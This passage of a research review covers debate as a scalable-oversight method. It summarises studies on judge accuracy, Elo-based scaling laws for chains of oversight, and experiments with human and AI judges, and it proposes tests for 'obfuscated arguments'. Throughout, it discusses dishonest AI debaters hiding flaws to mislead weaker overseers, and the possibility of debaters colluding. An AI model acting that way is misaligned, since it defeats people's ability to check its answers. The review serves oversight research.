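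Elasky and colleagues say that the concern about obfuscated arguments does not directly apply to their protocol, because the concern assumes a single argument and a single rebuttal. But Barnes and Christiano found the problem in debates with many rounds. A better reason is that the debaters in Elasky and colleagues' protocol never split a claim into subclaims, and no training rewarded them for hiding a flaw.

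Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied how much less capable an overseer can be than the system it oversees. They had many pairs of models play four games, including debate, and rated each model's skill with Elo scores, as in chess. They then compared this skill with the model's general ability, as measured by Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of language models. In debates about TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, more capable models were better judges but no better at misleading a judge. This is encouraging because it suggests that a good judge can withstand a much more capable debater.

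Engels and colleagues used the fitted curves to calculate how often a chain of oversight would succeed, in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then oversees the next. For a total gap of 400 points, the chain succeeds 51.7% of the time with debate and between 9.4% and 13.5% of the time with the other three games. In chess, a player who is 400 points weaker can expect to score about one point in 11 games. Even debate fails almost half the time at this gap, and success rates fall further as the gap grows.

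These percentages are calculated from fitted curves and assume that the debaters compete rather than collude. On BoolQ, another set of questions, more capable models were hardly better as judges. If strong models could build obfuscated arguments, debaters' skill should at some point rise with their ability. Short factual questions leave little room for such arguments, so a flat curve on TruthfulQA doesn't rule out such a rise in stronger models.

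### Hidden texts and human judges

Earlier experiments mostly gave the debaters a text that the judge couldn't see. Michael and colleagues (2023) hired members of New York University's debate team to argue about QuALITY stories. Samuel Bowman, who worked on the study, said in his talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* that judges reached about 84% accuracy, roughly ten points more than with consultancy. Even after months of practice, the judges confidently chose the wrong answer to 6% or 7% of the questions. Khan and colleagues (2024) used language models as debaters and found that more persuasive ones led judges to better answers. Kenton and colleagues (2024) also tested mathematics, code and logic, and found weaker and less consistent benefits when the judge could see everything the debaters saw. According to the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, one early comparison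 was flawed because the AI judge accepted a lone consultant's answer about 90% of the time. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) used a better-calibrated judge and still found that training the debaters improved its verdicts.

The experiments with stories left little room for obfuscated arguments, because debaters who continue long enough will have quoted the whole story. Part of this research left out recursion on purpose. *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* describes debates with no tree of claims, in which the judge weighs the entire argument, even though some questions may then become impossible to resolve. Bowman said that his approach would fail for answers that can be justified only by listing exponentially many cases. He wanted judges to stay undecided until they had fully satisfactory evidence.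 An obfuscated argument should then leave the judge undecided, which is safe, but an equally long and fragile honest argument should have the same effect.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate with human judges and no hidden text. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements about little-known scientific and technical developments, such as mirror life. Each had three turns of at most 100 words. The researchers arranged for about half of the judges to start with a mistaken belief about the general topic. Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy made no significant difference.

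This is a real improvement, but guessing between two statements would be right 50% of the time. Carro and colleagues also claim that the benefit carried over to related questions, where accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%. That difference was far from statistically significant (p = 1.0), so it is no evidence of a lasting correction.

Combining several human judges worked better. With votes weighted, their accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Panels of language models did not improve significantly with any of the methods, even as the panels grew, as one would expect if the models made the same mistakes. In panels of similar models, those that started in the minority abandoned right answers more often than they corrected wrong ones, while in diverse panels the reverse was true. Among single AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4% after reading the debates, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from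 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance.

With 300 words a side and no subclaims, these debates were also too short to contain a long argument with a hidden flaw.

### What an adequate experiment would need

Irving complained in 2025 that experiments were too weak to detect obfuscated arguments. That is still true of the results published since, although the models are much better. Larger samples alone wouldn't help, because someone in the debate must also be able to hide a flaw and have a reason to do so.

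Barnes asks for very reliable verdicts instead of a significant gain because proving a gain takes many cases, so each one has to be quick and shallow. If debate gives 84% accuracy and consultancy 74%, experimenters would need roughly 260 debates and 260 consultancies for an 80% chance of finding a significant difference. But 29 debates in a row without a mistake are enough to reject, at the usual 5% level, the possibility that judges are wrong at least 10% of the time. A team could spend hours on each of those 29 debates.

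But a perfect record would mean little if the dishonest debaters were bad at hiding flaws. To make sure a hidden flaw exists, experimenters could use the factoring example. They would multiply two large primes and have Alice argue that the product is prime, so they would know which subclaims are false but neither debater would. A trained Bob should then be able to give probabilities that Alice can't profitably attack. Guan and Hou propose running similar stress tests, with deep trees and hidden flaws, only after the debaters have learned the basic game.

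Such a test would show whether Bob can resist a false argument, but not whether an honest Alice can find a stable argument for what she knows. Pfau's "proof advice" questions, about textbook proofs hidden from the judge, address this second problem. He expects language models to carry over much of what they learn on checkable tasks to looser questions anyway, so he thinks the practical value of debate depends on the resources needed to make that transfer more reliable. The experiments so far have used mathematics, code, puzzles, stories and factual claims. Kenton and colleagues name tasks without an automatic check as an important next step, where researchers will need another way to find out who was right.
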